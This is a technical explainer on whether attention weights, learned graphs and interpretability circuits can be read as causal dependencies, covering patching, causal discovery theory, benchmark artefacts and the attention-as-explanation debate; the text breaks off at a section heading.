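# Can attention maps, learned graphs and circuits be read as true dependencies?

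## What a learned edge can mean

A neural network is a program that turns numbers into other numbers through many layers of simple arithmetic. A training procedure, rather than a programmer, sets its rules by adjusting many internal numbers until the outputs fit a set of examples. The trained network often contains something that looks like a diagram of what depends on what, such as a table of weights between the words of a sentence or between the speed sensors along a highway. A graph is a set of points (nodes) with links (edges) between them, and a *learned edge* is any such pairwise weight or link inside a trained network.

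Scientists tend to read learned edges as discoveries. Wu, Pan and colleagues (2019), for example, wrote in *Graph WaveNet for Deep Spatial-Temporal Graph Modeling* that their traffic forecaster would "discover hidden spatial dependencies by itself". Safety researchers have a related interest, because if the inside of a network mirrors the process that produced its data, the edges are evidence of what the network has understood. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) connects that possibility to safety and reliability. Either reading may be right in a given case, but an edge can also describe only the program's arithmetic. Some edges don't even describe that, because deleting them doesn't change the output.

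### Where the edges come from

The best-known learned edges are attention weights. They belong to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, which Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017) introduced in *Attention Is All You Need*. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a list of numbers, for each one. From each vector it computes three more: a query, a key and a value. To update a token, the network multiplies that token's query with the key of every token, which gives one score per pair. It turns the scores into weights and adds up the values in those proportions:

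$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$, $K$ and $V$ stack the queries, keys and values of all tokens, and $d_k$ is the length of a key. The softmax function exponentiates each score and divides by the total, so scores of 2, 1 and 0 become weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. An attention map is the table of these weights. Softmax never outputs an exact zero for a finite score, so every permitted pair of tokens gets some weight, even if the tokens are unrelated. The encoder of the original transformer had six layers with eight attention units ("heads") in each, so it produced 48 maps for a single sentence. Vaswani and colleagues suggested that attention might make models more interpretable, and researchers have long disputed whether it does.

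A graph neural network starts from a graph that somebody supplies, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule. Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, put many such networks into one scheme. Each node $i$ has a state $s_i$. In every round it adds up the messages from its neighbours into a total $a_i$ and then updates itself:

$$a_i=\sum_{j\text{ linked to }i}M(s_i,s_j,\ell_{ij}),\qquad s_i^{\text{new}}=U(s_i,a_i)$$

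The sum runs over the neighbours $j$ of node $i$, and $\ell_{ij}$ describes the link between $i$ and $j$. Training sets the functions $M$ and $U$, which may differ from round to round. After the last round, a readout function turns all the node states into one prediction. The links are inputs here. The learned edges come afterwards, from an explanation method that picks out a small subgraph as the part that mattered for the prediction.

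Sometimes nobody knows the graph, and the network has to make its own. Wu and colleagues gave each traffic sensor two trainable vectors, one for its role as a source and one for its role as a target, and computed

$$\tilde{A}=\text{softmax}(\text{ReLU}(E_1E_2^{T}))$$

where $E_1$ and $E_2$ hold those vectors and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The result is a learned adjacency matrix: for the 207 sensors of their Los Angeles data, a table of 207 by 207 weights. They added ReLU to eliminate weak connections, though the softmax that follows turns each zero back into a positive weight. Training rewards the table for one thing, a smaller error in the speed forecast. Nothing in that objective pays for matching the roads.

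The remaining kind of edge comes from analysing a network's internal components. In a network's *computation graph*, the nodes are these components and the edges are the connections that carry values between them. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers consider responsible for one behaviour. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) looked for the part of GPT-2 small, an early language model, that completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". They arrived at a circuit of 26 attention heads.

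Researchers test such a circuit by interfering with it. *Ablation* removes a component or replaces its output with a neutral value. Zero is an arbitrary choice and gave Wang and colleagues noisy results, so they used the component's average output over similar sentences with unrelated names. *Patching* replaces a component's activation (the value it computes) with the one it has on another input. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers can run the model on "The Louvre is in", save the activations, then run it on the Colosseum sentence with one saved activation pasted in and see whether the output shifts towards "Paris". Ablating the same component might ruin the answer only because the component also carried the information that the text is English. The Louvre patch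 avoids this problem because it changes the landmark while keeping the language the same. The terms are used inconsistently, and *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) treats patching as one type of ablation.

Patching a component changes what every later component receives from it, while patching an edge, as *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) defines it, changes only what a single receiver gets. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) describes the usual way to test edges, which is to overwrite the value on an edge, rerun the model, compare the outputs, and work backwards from the output through the edges that made a difference.

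A null result from such a test does not prove that an edge is unused. Suppose a component C gives the right answer if either A or B delivers the right signal. Corrupting A alone then changes nothing because B still delivers the signal, even though the edge from A is a working backup. If C needs both signals, corrupting A alone breaks the behaviour, but restoring A alone in a corrupted run does not repair it. Heimersheim and Nanda conclude that patching tests what is necessary when it corrupts a signal and what is sufficient when it restores one. According to Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, a positive result establishes that the particular ablation had an effect on the prompts tested, but not that the behaviour resides only in that circuit.

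### Causes in the world

To ask whether an edge matches a real dependency, one needs a definition of a real dependency. The standard tool is the *structural causal model*: a set of variables with one equation for each, listing what the variable directly depends on. Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, write it as

$$X_i \leftarrow f_i(Pa_i, U_i)$$

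where $Pa_i$ stands for the direct causes of $X_i$ and $U_i$ for outside influences that nobody measured. Draw an arrow from each direct cause to its effect and the result is a graph.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) uses a gas grill as an example. The gas level equals the knob setting if the gas is connected. The flame equals the gas level if someone presses the igniter. The meat cooks according to the flame if the meat is on the grill. So the gas level is a direct cause of the flame, and the knob setting is an indirect cause through the gas level. Whether a cause is direct depends on which variables the model includes. If the model left out the gas level, the knob setting would be a direct cause of the flame.

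An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value, overriding its usual equation while all the other equations stay in force. For example, if someone pours kerosene on the grill and lights a low flame with a match, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level stays where the knob set it. Someone who merely sees a low flame learns something about the knob's setting, while someone who lights one with kerosene learns nothing about it.

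Much of the confusion over learned edges comes from mixing up three graphs. The *data-generating graph* shows the direct causal links among the variables that produced the data. The *pattern of association* links two variables whenever knowing one helps predict the other, including when they share a cause but neither affects the other. How much of the data-generating graph can be recovered from these associations is a separate question. The computation graph describes only the network's own computation.

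The computation graph is also causal, because changing an input changes the output, and this makes it easy to mistake dependencies in the model for dependencies in the world. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, treat a model's inputs as causes of its output, but warn that this doesn't bear on causes outside the computer, where the arrow may run the other way. For example, a program that diagnoses flu from a fever has an arrow from fever to diagnosis, although in the patient the flu causes the fever.

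Someone who reports a learned edge may be claiming that the network uses the edge to produce its output (a *claim about the model*) or that the edge matches a dependency in the data-generating graph (a *claim about the world*).

### The lamp and the meter

Take a greenhouse with one electric lamp. Let $X_1$ be the hours the lamp is lit each day, $X_2$ the daily reading of the lamp's electricity meter, and $Y$ the growth of the seedlings. Light makes the seedlings grow, and the meter follows the lamp with a small error. In suitable units:

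$$Y = X_1 + U,\qquad X_2 = X_1 + e$$

Let $X_1$ and $U$ have variance 1 and let the meter's error $e$ have variance 0.01, with all three independent. The lamp hours and the meter correlate at 0.995. Predicting growth from the lamp hours gives a mean squared error of 1.00, and predicting it from the meter gives 1.01. With a modest amount of data, nobody could tell the two models apart by accuracy, and a training method that selects few inputs may well keep only the meter, which is the wrong input. Suppose it does, and the trained model is $\hat{Y}=X_2$.

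The edge from the meter to the prediction is true of the model and false of the world. Different experiments bring out the two facts:

| Experiment | Model's prediction | Seedlings |
|---|---|---|
| Type a higher meter reading into the model | rises | no change |
| Type more lamp hours into the model | no change | no change |
| Wind the real meter forward | rises | no change |
| Leave the real lamp on longer | rises | grow more |

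The first two rows are experiments on the model, of the same type as ablation and patching, and they settle the claim about the model. They cannot test the claim about the world, because they don't involve the seedlings. That requires an experiment in the greenhouse, and the choice of experiment matters. If someone leaves the lamp on longer, the prediction and the plants change together, so the model passes. If someone winds the meter forward, only the prediction changes, so the model fails.

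Methods that divide the credit for a prediction among its inputs run into the same problem. Many of them use Shapley values. An input's Shapley value is the average change in the prediction when that input becomes known, taken over every order in which the inputs could become known one at a time. The inputs that are still unknown have to be filled in with some values. The *interventional* version draws these without regard to the known inputs, while the *observational* version draws values that normally go with the known ones. Janzing and colleagues work through a function that returns $X_1$ and ignores $X_2$, where $X_2$ is an exact copy of $X_1$ and both are 0 or 1 with equal probability. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. The interventional version credits all 0.5 to $X_1$. The observational version credits 0.25 to each input, so $X_2$ gets half the credit even though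 the function ignores it.

Janzing and colleagues took this as a reason to drop the observational version. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, replied that the choice depends on what one wants to know. To test the rankings as explanations of a model, they trained one on loan records to predict default and simulated applicants resetting their top-ranked features to the average. Predicted risk fell far more when applicants followed the interventional ranking than when they followed the observational one. To test how well the rankings reveal relationships in nature, they took real gene-activity data from leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then fitted a sparse linear model, which tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. In this test, the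 observational ranking recovered more of the 40 genes.

A ranking that is "true to the data" in this sense can still be wrong about the world. The observational ranking did better because it spread credit across correlated genes, including some causal genes that the sparse model had dropped. But it also gives credit to correlated genes that have no causal effect. In the greenhouse, it would split the credit about evenly between the lamp and the meter, which describes the associations correctly but doesn't show which of the two makes plants grow. Chen and colleagues also got a similar improvement with the interventional ranking by switching to a training penalty that keeps correlated genes together. This changed the model's weights but not the data or the 40 genes.

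Researchers still disagree about which version to use. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) contrasts Janzing's group, which recommends the interventional version, with Aas, Jullum and Løland, who recommend the other. They object that the interventional version evaluates the model on inputs that never occur, such as, in the greenhouse, a lamp that is off with its meter running fast. The objection is fair if the aim is to describe normal operation, but that combination shows which input the model uses.

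### One word, two meanings

"Faithfulness" is a technical term in both literatures discussed here, but its two meanings are unrelated.

*Explanation faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation shows what drives a model's output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish it from plausibility, which is how convincing the explanation is to people. They imagine a judge who sees a program's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with a persuasive explanation that does not match the computation. This may be the worst case, since the judge will rely on the explanation. They also argue that faithfulness should be treated as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will be wrong somewhere. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still calls measuring faithfulness an open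 validation problem, with different proxy measures leading to different conclusions. Circuit researchers use the word more narrowly. Wang and colleagues call a circuit faithful if it performs the task as well as the whole model.

*Causal faithfulness* is the assumption that every independence in the data follows from the data-generating graph, and none from exact cancellation. Suppose $X$ raises $Y$ by one unit, $Y$ raises $Z$ by two, and $X$ also directly lowers $Z$ by two. The two effects cancel, so $X$ and $Z$ are uncorrelated even though $X$ is a direct cause of $Z$. A method that infers edges from associations will miss this one. In linear models, such exact cancellation has probability zero, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy regards as grounds for a working rule, not a law of nature. Rohekar and colleagues need causal faithfulness to read a causal graph from attention weights.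 Whether those weights faithfully explain the transformer's output is a separate question.

### Scoring a learned graph

When the true graph is known, researchers can score the learned edges against it, commonly with AUROC or F1. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen true edge has a higher weight than a randomly chosen false one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For example, suppose two true edges have weights 0.9 and 0.4, and three false ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The true edge has the higher weight in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. The F1 score requires a cut-off, and only edges with weights above it are selected. F1 is $2PR/(P+R)$, where precision $P$ is the share of selected edges that are true and recall $R$ is the share of true edges that are selected. A cut-off of 0.5 selects one true edge and one false one in the example, so precision, recall and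 F1 are all 0.5.

AUROC and F1 can differ widely when true edges are rare, as they usually are. A hundred variables allow 9,900 directed edges. Suppose 100 are real, and a method flags 90 of those along with a tenth of the other 9,800. Its AUROC, counting ties as half a win, is 0.90, but 980 of its 1,070 flagged edges are false, and its F1 is 0.15.

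## What data can and cannot reveal about a causal graph

Even a perfect method can recover a causal graph only as far as the data and the method's assumptions rule out the alternatives. A graph is *identifiable* if they rule out every graph but one. Often they leave several, and then better prediction doesn't help, because the remaining graphs all predict equally well. (Circuits raise a similar problem, since different circuits can reproduce the same behaviour.)

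### Chains, forks and colliders

Causal discovery is the study of how to infer causal graphs from data. Most of its results concern graphs without cycles, where no variable affects itself through a loop of arrows. A path through three variables in such a graph is a chain, a fork or a collider.

In a *chain*, A → C → B, A affects B through C. In a *fork*, A ← C → B, C is a common cause of A and B. In both, A and B are associated, but not among cases with the same value of C. In a *collider*, A → C ← B, A and B are independent overall but become associated among cases with the same value of C. Suppose a grower sets the light and water for each tray of seedlings independently, and both make the seedlings grow. A tray's light then gives no information about its water, but among trays that grew equally well, those with less water tend to have had more light.

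The rule of *d-separation* extends this to graphs of any size. Let S be the set of variables whose values one already knows. S blocks a path at a chain or fork if it contains the middle variable, and at a collider if it contains neither the collider nor anything the collider affects. If S blocks every path between A and B, it d-separates them, and A and B are independent given S. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026), in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards*, point out that this inference from d-separation to independence holds by construction once one describes the data with a structural causal model whose outside influences are independent of one another. Inferring the graph from the independences requires causal faithfulness, and even then more than one graph may fit.

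### Graphs that fit equally well

Take a linear chain X → Y → Z with Gaussian (bell-curve) noise and every variable scaled to variance 1. X and Y correlate at 0.8, Y and Z at 0.5, and X and Z at 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The partial correlation of X and Z, which is what remains of their correlation once Y is known, is

$$\rho_{XZ\cdot Y}=\frac{0.4-0.8\times 0.5}{\sqrt{(1-0.8^2)(1-0.5^2)}}=0$$

So X and Z have no direct link. But the reversed chain and the fork imply exactly the same correlations. Verma and Pearl (1990), in *Equivalence and Synthesis of Causal Models*, trace this to Bayes' rule: $P(x)P(y|x)$ and $P(y)P(x|y)$ are two ways of writing the same joint distribution, so anyone who has the numbers for one graph can compute the numbers for the other. More data of the same type will never separate the three graphs, although they disagree about what happens when someone intervenes on Y:

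| Graph | Effect on X of raising Y by 1 | Effect on Z of raising Y by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | 0 | 0.5 |
| X ← Y ← Z | 0.8 | 0 |
| X ← Y → Z | 0.8 | 0.5 |

The collider X → Y ← Z is different because it would make X and Z uncorrelated. More generally, Verma and Pearl showed that two graphs imply the same independences exactly when they have the same links, ignoring direction, and the same colliders whose outer variables are not linked. All the graphs that agree in this way form a *Markov equivalence class*, which *Towards Realistic Models of Change* (2026) describes as the set of alternative causal structures that could have generated the distribution.

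Researchers draw the class as a partially directed graph, with an arrow where the direction is the same in every member and a plain line where it differs. The number of arrows varies widely. In the greenhouse, light and water both affect growth, which makes growth a collider, and growth determines the weight of the harvest. The collider fixes the arrows from light and water. The link between growth and harvest must then point towards harvest, because the reverse would create a new collider between light and harvest at growth, which the data rule out. Observation alone therefore fixes all three arrows. By contrast, a path of 50 variables without colliders has 50 equivalent graphs, one for each variable where the arrows could start, and its partially directed graph has no arrows.

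Verma and Pearl also give a procedure for finding the class. For each pair of variables, it searches for a set of other variables that makes the two independent, and links them if there is none. Then, for each unlinked pair with a common neighbour, it checks whether the two stay independent when the neighbour is added to the set that made them independent. If they don't, the neighbour is a collider. The widely used PC algorithm follows a similar procedure.

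### Filling in a masked variable

Many networks learn by predicting a hidden part of the input from the rest. Masked language models do this with words. In the simple case of jointly Gaussian variables, according to *On the Inductive Bias of Masked Language Modeling* (2021), this is analogous to regressing each variable on all the others. If Y is the hidden variable in the chain, the weights are

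$$b_X=\frac{0.8-0.5\times0.4}{1-0.4^2}\approx0.71,\qquad b_Z=\frac{0.5-0.8\times0.4}{1-0.4^2}\approx0.21$$

In the chain X → Y → Z, Z has no influence on Y, but it gets weight because adding it to X reduces the squared error in predicting Y from 0.36 to 0.32. The weights are the same for the reversed chain, where Z causes Y and X is an effect of Y, so the effect gets more than three times the weight of the cause. They are also the same for the fork, where neither input causes Y.

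Weight can even go to a variable that is unrelated to the hidden one. Let growth be light plus water plus noise, all three independent with variance 1. The best linear prediction of a tray's light is then

$$\text{light}\approx0.5\times\text{growth}-0.5\times\text{water}$$

Light and water are uncorrelated and neither affects the other. But water gets as large a weight as growth in predicting light, because good growth on little water suggests plenty of light. Water is a "spouse" of light, meaning another cause of one of its effects.

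The light and water example follows a more general formula. (The chain needs a longer version, because its noise terms have unequal variances.) Uhler, Raskutti and colleagues (2013), in *Geometry of the faithfulness assumption in causal inference*, work out the inverse covariance matrix of a linear model whose noise terms all have variance 1. From it, the weight on variable $j$ when predicting variable $i$ from all the others is

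$$b_{ij}=\frac{a_{ij}-\sum_k a_{ik}a_{jk}}{1+\sum_k a_{ik}^2}$$

Here $a_{ij}$ is the strength of the arrow between $i$ and $j$, in either direction, and $a_{ik}$ and $a_{jk}$ are the strengths of the arrows from $i$ and $j$ into a third variable $k$. The numerator includes the effects that $i$ and $j$ share, and it is the same whichever way the arrow between them points. Its two terms can cancel, which gives a direct cause zero weight.

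Loh and Bühlmann (2013), in *High-dimensional learning of linear causal networks via inverse covariance estimation*, therefore use the inverse covariance matrix only as a first step. Its nonzero entries give an undirected graph that joins each variable to its causes, effects and spouses (the other causes of its effects). Loh and Bühlmann then search for the best directed graph compatible with this undirected one. A variable's causes, effects and spouses make up its *Markov blanket*, which *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning* (2026) defines as the smallest set of variables that makes all the others irrelevant for predicting that variable. Markov blankets also apply beyond linear models. *Promises and Pitfalls of Generative Masked Language Modeling* (2024) notes that in an undirected graphical model, the distribution of the masked positions depends only on their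 Markov blanket.

Training a model to fill in a masked variable recovers at best the variable's Markov blanket, not its causes. A real network may not recover even the blanket, because it can rely on a near-copy outside it, such as the greenhouse meter, with almost no loss of accuracy. *Causal-JEPA* (2026), which trains a model of object interactions by masking whole objects, warns that the variables needed to fill in an object need not be its causes.

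### What has to hold

Recovering even the equivalence class requires several assumptions, including causal faithfulness. Exact cancellations, which violate faithfulness, are improbable, but we cannot distinguish them from near cancellations with finite data. Uhler and colleagues measured how common near cancellations are by simulating random graphs with arrow strengths drawn evenly between −1 and 1. They counted a model as a near violation if some partial correlation that should be clearly nonzero was smaller than a threshold. With ten variables and about two neighbours per variable, nearly all models were near violations at a threshold of 0.1, about 90% at 0.01 and about 70% at 0.001. The sampling error of a correlation is about $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ observations, so detecting a correlation of 0.01 requires well over 10,000 observations. Excluding weak arrows helped in sparse graphs but hardly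 at all in dense ones, where many paths can offset each other. These rates depend on drawing arrow strengths evenly, and nobody knows how arrow strengths are distributed in nature.

Methods that test correlations need a slightly different assumption, because variables can be uncorrelated and still dependent. Kugler and colleagues give the example $X_2=X_1+N_2$ and $X_3=2X_1-X_2+N_3$, with independent non-Gaussian noise of variance 1. $X_2$ directly causes $X_3$ and the two are dependent, but their correlation is zero. A method that tests correlations would therefore delete the link even though causal faithfulness holds.

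The procedure also assumes no *latent confounders*, which are unmeasured common causes of measured variables. Without that assumption, the correlation between X and Y in the chain could come from a hidden variable that affects both. The Fast Causal Inference (FCI) algorithm allows for latent confounders. It outputs a *partial ancestral graph*, the type of graph that Rohekar and colleagues extract from attention. Each end of a link carries one of three marks. An arrowhead means that the variable at that end does not cause the other one, a tail means that it does, possibly through intermediate variables, and a circle means that the data don't determine whether it does. For the chain, FCI would put a circle at both ends of every link.

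Some causal conclusions are possible even when there may be hidden causes. In the greenhouse, the data still support the arrow from growth to harvest. If a hidden factor explained that association, growth would be a collider between light and the hidden factor, and light would help predict the harvest among trays with equal growth. It doesn't, so growth must affect the harvest. The link from light to growth, however, keeps a circle at its light end. Hidden causes also enlarge the Markov blanket. By the definition in *A Recursive Decomposition Framework for Causal Structure Learning*, the blanket then includes variables connected to the masked one only through hidden common causes, so a masked predictor will give weight to those too.

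The data has to record the right variables. Suppose we record only a noisy reading of Y in the chain, and this reading has a correlation of 0.9 with Y. The partial correlation of X and Z given the reading is then about 0.12 instead of zero, so with enough data, a correct test will report a direct link between X and Z that doesn't exist.

Having enough data is a separate assumption, and a demanding one for neural methods. In *Since Faithfulness Fails*, Olko, Gajewski and colleagues (2025) simulated 90 datasets from graphs with only five variables. They generated the data with small neural networks and fitted networks of the same design, training a separate one for every variable and every possible set of causes. They then scored every possible graph, so neither a poor search nor the wrong type of model could explain a failure. With 8,000 observations, this method recovered the right equivalence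 class for 35 of the 90 datasets and got almost 25% of the edges wrong on average. With 2,500 observations, it recovered the right class for 34.

Practical methods have to take shortcuts, and they did worse. Olko and colleagues tuned four neural methods on the same data and scored them against the equivalence class, so that undetermined directions didn't count against them. On graphs of ten variables, the F1 scores ranged from 0.52 to 0.61. The methods made more errors where the data came closer to violating causal faithfulness, and more observations did not consistently help. Olko and colleagues conclude that the current approach has reached a fundamental limit. That may be too strong, since all their data came from randomly initialised networks. But the result shows that a flexible network and thousands of observations are not enough to recover the equivalence class reliably, even when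 every textbook assumption holds.

### What buys direction

Time order is the simplest extra information, because effects don't precede their causes. Uhler and colleagues show that, for three variables, a known order also removes the problem of near cancellation, because each possible arrow then has a single coefficient that can be tested directly. A network that forecasts from the past also benefits, because its inputs come too early to include effects of the variable it predicts. A theorem for lagged time series builds on this advantage. But time order doesn't rule out hidden causes. Verma and Pearl describe data that seem to require an arrow from $a$ to $b$ even though $b$ happened first, and a hidden common cause explains the apparent contradiction.

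Without time order, the shape of the noise can help identify the causal direction. Let X and N be independent coin flips worth +1 or −1, and let Y = X + N. Predicting Y from X leaves the error N, which is independent of X. The best linear prediction of X from Y is Y/2. Its error is 0 when Y is 2 or −2, but +1 or −1 when Y is 0, so the error depends on Y. Only the true direction, from X to Y, leaves an error independent of the predictor. If X and N were Gaussian, both directions would leave an independent error, which is why the earlier chain is ambiguous.

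*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) summarises the theorems on when data can identify a causal graph. Shimizu and colleagues proved in 2006 that the whole graph is identifiable if the effects are linear, the noise is additive and non-Gaussian, and there are no hidden common causes. This model is called LiNGAM. A similar result holds for nonlinear effects with additive noise, even if the noise is Gaussian. Linear Gaussian models are identifiable if all the error variances are equal or known. Changing the units of one variable breaks the equal-variance condition, so this result depends on having the right scale.

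These assumptions can lead to opposite conclusions from the same data. *Demystifying amortized causal discovery with transformers* (Montagna, Cairney-Leeming and colleagues, 2024) uses a case where a linear effect of X on Y with non-Gaussian noise produces exactly the same distribution as a nonlinear effect of Y on X with additive noise. Someone who assumes the effect is linear will infer that X causes Y, while someone who assumes it is nonlinear will infer that Y causes X. Such cases are rare, but this one is a good test for a neural network.

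The network was CSIvA, a transformer that takes in a whole dataset and outputs a causal graph. It is trained on synthetic datasets with known graphs, and earlier researchers had hoped that learning from examples would reduce the need for explicit assumptions. When Montagna and colleagues trained it only on data from the linear version, it correctly identified that version's direction. When they trained it only on the curved version, it identified the opposite direction, and when they trained it on an even mix, it did no better than chance. It was also at chance on linear Gaussian data, as theory requires, and close to chance on types of mechanism absent from its training. Training on several types together cut the error on linear and nonlinear data from about 0.5 to about 0.2. The method therefore still relies on assumptions, which are now made through the choice of training data.

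Interventions reveal the direction of arrows without any assumption about noise. *Characterizing and Learning Equivalence Classes of Causal DAGs under Interventions* (2018) represents each intervention as an additional variable with an arrow into its target. Suppose someone intervenes on Y. If X is a cause of Y, the intervention and X both have arrows into Y, so they collide there. If X is an effect of Y, they don't collide. The two graphs therefore have different colliders and can be distinguished by Verma and Pearl's criterion. This means one experiment on Y is enough to find the direction of both arrows in the chain X, Y, Z. For the path of 50 variables, an experiment near the middle shows which side the arrows start on, so repeated halving finds the starting point in at most five experiments.

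Natural differences between environments can sometimes serve as interventions. If a variable keeps the same direct causes and nothing changes its own equation, its relation to those causes should hold in every environment. Suppose the variance of X in the chain is 4 in a second dataset instead of 1. The slope for predicting Y from X remains 0.8, but the slope for predicting X from Y rises from 0.8 to about 1.1. Invariant causal prediction, which Peters and colleagues introduced in 2016, looks for relationships that stay stable across environments. It cannot help if the environments don't differ, or if they differ in the equation of the variable under study.

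### Benchmarks that give away the answer

Researchers usually test discovery methods on simulated data, where they know the true graph. Some methods did surprisingly well on these tests. NOTEARS, published in 2018, turns the search for a graph into a smooth optimisation problem. It minimises the squared error of predicting each variable from its proposed causes, with a constraint that forbids cycles. It often recovered the directions of arrows on linear Gaussian data, even though such data can generally determine only the equivalence class of the graph.

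Reisach and colleagues found that the reason lies in the variances. In a typical simulation, a variable's variance comes from its causes plus added noise, so variance tends to grow along the arrows. Suppose A has variance 1 and B is A plus noise of variance 1, so that B has variance 2. The graph A → B leaves a squared error of 1 for A and 1 for B, for a total of 2. The graph B → A leaves 2 for B and 0.5 for A, for a total of 2.5, so minimising squared error picks the right arrow. But if A is recorded in units a tenth as large, its variance becomes 100, the totals become 101 and 52, and the same method picks the wrong arrow. If both variables are rescaled to variance 1, the totals are equal.

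Reisach and colleagues measured the leak with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that run from a lower to a higher variance. At 0.5, variance gives no information about causal order. Varsortability averaged above 0.94 in their linear simulations. They then wrote a deliberately naive method that sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it, and it matched NOTEARS and its successor GOLEM. When they rescaled every variable to variance 1, NOTEARS did far worse, and neither NOTEARS nor GOLEM recovered even the equivalence class. In a real dataset on protein signalling, varsortability was 0.57, close to chance.

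Later work has confirmed the leak and found others. *A Topological Sorting Criterion for Random Causal Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2026) again measured extremely high varsortability in simulations without rescaling. *Composable Causality* (2026) found varsortability of 0.93 in a new time-series benchmark and added rescaled versions, on which scores fell but stayed well above chance. Even after rescaling, the share of a variable's variance that the other variables explain can follow the causal order, a pattern that *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios* (2025) describes as R²-sortability. Both patterns seem weaker outside simulations. *Causal Graph Learning via Distributional Invariance of Cause-Effect Relationship* (2026) reports low sortability of both types on real-world graphs, though Kugler and colleagues cite other evidence that some real data have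 the pattern.

The problem applies directly to networks that output graphs. Yin, Gao and Yu (2025), in *Learning Causal Graphs at Scale*, train an attention model to turn datasets into adjacency matrices, using squared reconstruction error and the same ban on cycles as NOTEARS. They report large gains on synthetic data. But their loss depends on the scale of the variables, as NOTEARS's does, and their tasks share either one graph or one causal order, which gives the model considerable information about the answer. The learned graphs may still be correct, but a high score on such data isn't evidence that the model would find the arrows in data without these regularities.

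The choice of graphs can also make the right directions easy to recover. Kugler and colleagues tested FLOP, a method that finds only the equivalence class, and let it choose the remaining directions at random. On random graphs with 50 variables, it beat DirectLiNGAM, a version of LiNGAM, even though the data satisfied DirectLiNGAM's assumptions. This happened because the equivalence classes of these graphs are so small that few directions remain to guess. On a path of 50 variables without colliders, FLOP found the right links but had to guess their directions, and DirectLiNGAM did better. There is no obvious way to build a neutral benchmark. Keeping variances equal throughout a simulation removes the variance clue, but it also restricts the arrow strengths to a range where near violations of causal faithfulness are more common. Kugler and colleagues conjecture that removing one such artefact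 always introduces another.

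## Attention weights in text classifiers

Attention weights are the learned edges that people most often read as explanations. From 2019 on, researchers debated whether this reading is justified, mostly using programs that sort texts into categories, such as favourable and unfavourable film reviews. The dispute is about the model. It concerns whether the classifier relied on the word "waste", for example, not whether the word makes a film bad.

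Most of these classifiers used an encoder other than a transformer, usually an LSTM, to turn each word into a vector. An LSTM reads a text word by word and keeps a running summary, so each word's vector also held information about its neighbours. A single attention layer then took a weighted average of these vectors, and a final layer turned that average into a prediction. Because each word has one weight, people may highlight the words with the largest weights and take them to be the reasons for the prediction.

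### Comparing, shuffling and erasing

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) first compared attention weights with two other measures of a word's importance. The gradient measures how strongly the prediction responds to a tiny change in the word's input, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is removed. They compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, the share of word pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. On sentences from film reviews, τ between attention and gradients averaged about 0.35, which means the rankings agreed on roughly two-thirds of pairs, compared with half by chance. On posts about hockey or baseball, τ averaged 0.07 for one class and 0.21 for the other. When Jain and Wallace replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, τ rose to between 0.50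 and 0.79, depending on the dataset.

Low agreement between attention and gradients or leave-one-out scores doesn't prove that attention is the inaccurate measure. Jain and Wallace don't treat either of the other two as ground truth, and *Order in the Court* (2021) found that explanation methods tend to disagree with one another. Still, in the LSTM models, gradients and leave-one-out scores agreed more closely with each other than with attention.

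Jain and Wallace's other tests changed the weights directly and kept the word vectors fixed. They shuffled the weights of each text 100 times and found that the median change in the prediction was often small, even where one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the originals but changed the prediction by no more than 0.01. In one hostile review, the original weights were concentrated on "waste" and the alternative weights on "was", but the prediction was the same. They found very different alternatives for many texts. The main exception was hospital notes that the model classified as showing diabetes. Changing the weights did change those predictions, perhaps because they depended on a few telling words.

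Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, erased items by setting their attention weights to zero, rescaling the other weights to add up to one, and rerunning the final layer. This tests only which vectors the final layer uses, not which original words, so it is an easy test for attention to pass. Erasing the heaviest item usually changed the output more than erasing a random one, but in the vast majority of texts it didn't change the chosen category, even in models that typically attended to ten or fewer sentences. Some of this doesn't count against attention, because a question about sport may mention sport in several sentences, any one of which is enough to classify it.

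To allow for such repetition, Serrano and Smith erased attention weights one after another, from the top of a ranking down, until the category changed. A better ranking should need fewer erasures. Ranking by attention beat a random order, but ranking by gradient did better. In all 16 combinations of dataset and model with an encoder, the gradient ranking was faster on at least 1.6 times as many texts as the attention ranking was. Without an encoder, attention did about as well as gradients or better. Together with the jump in τ that Jain and Wallace found, this suggests that the encoder causes much of the mismatch between attention and importance. An LSTM can spread the evidence from one word across the vectors of many others, so a high weight on a word's vector doesn't necessarily mean that the word itself mattered.

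### Why the weights need not be unique

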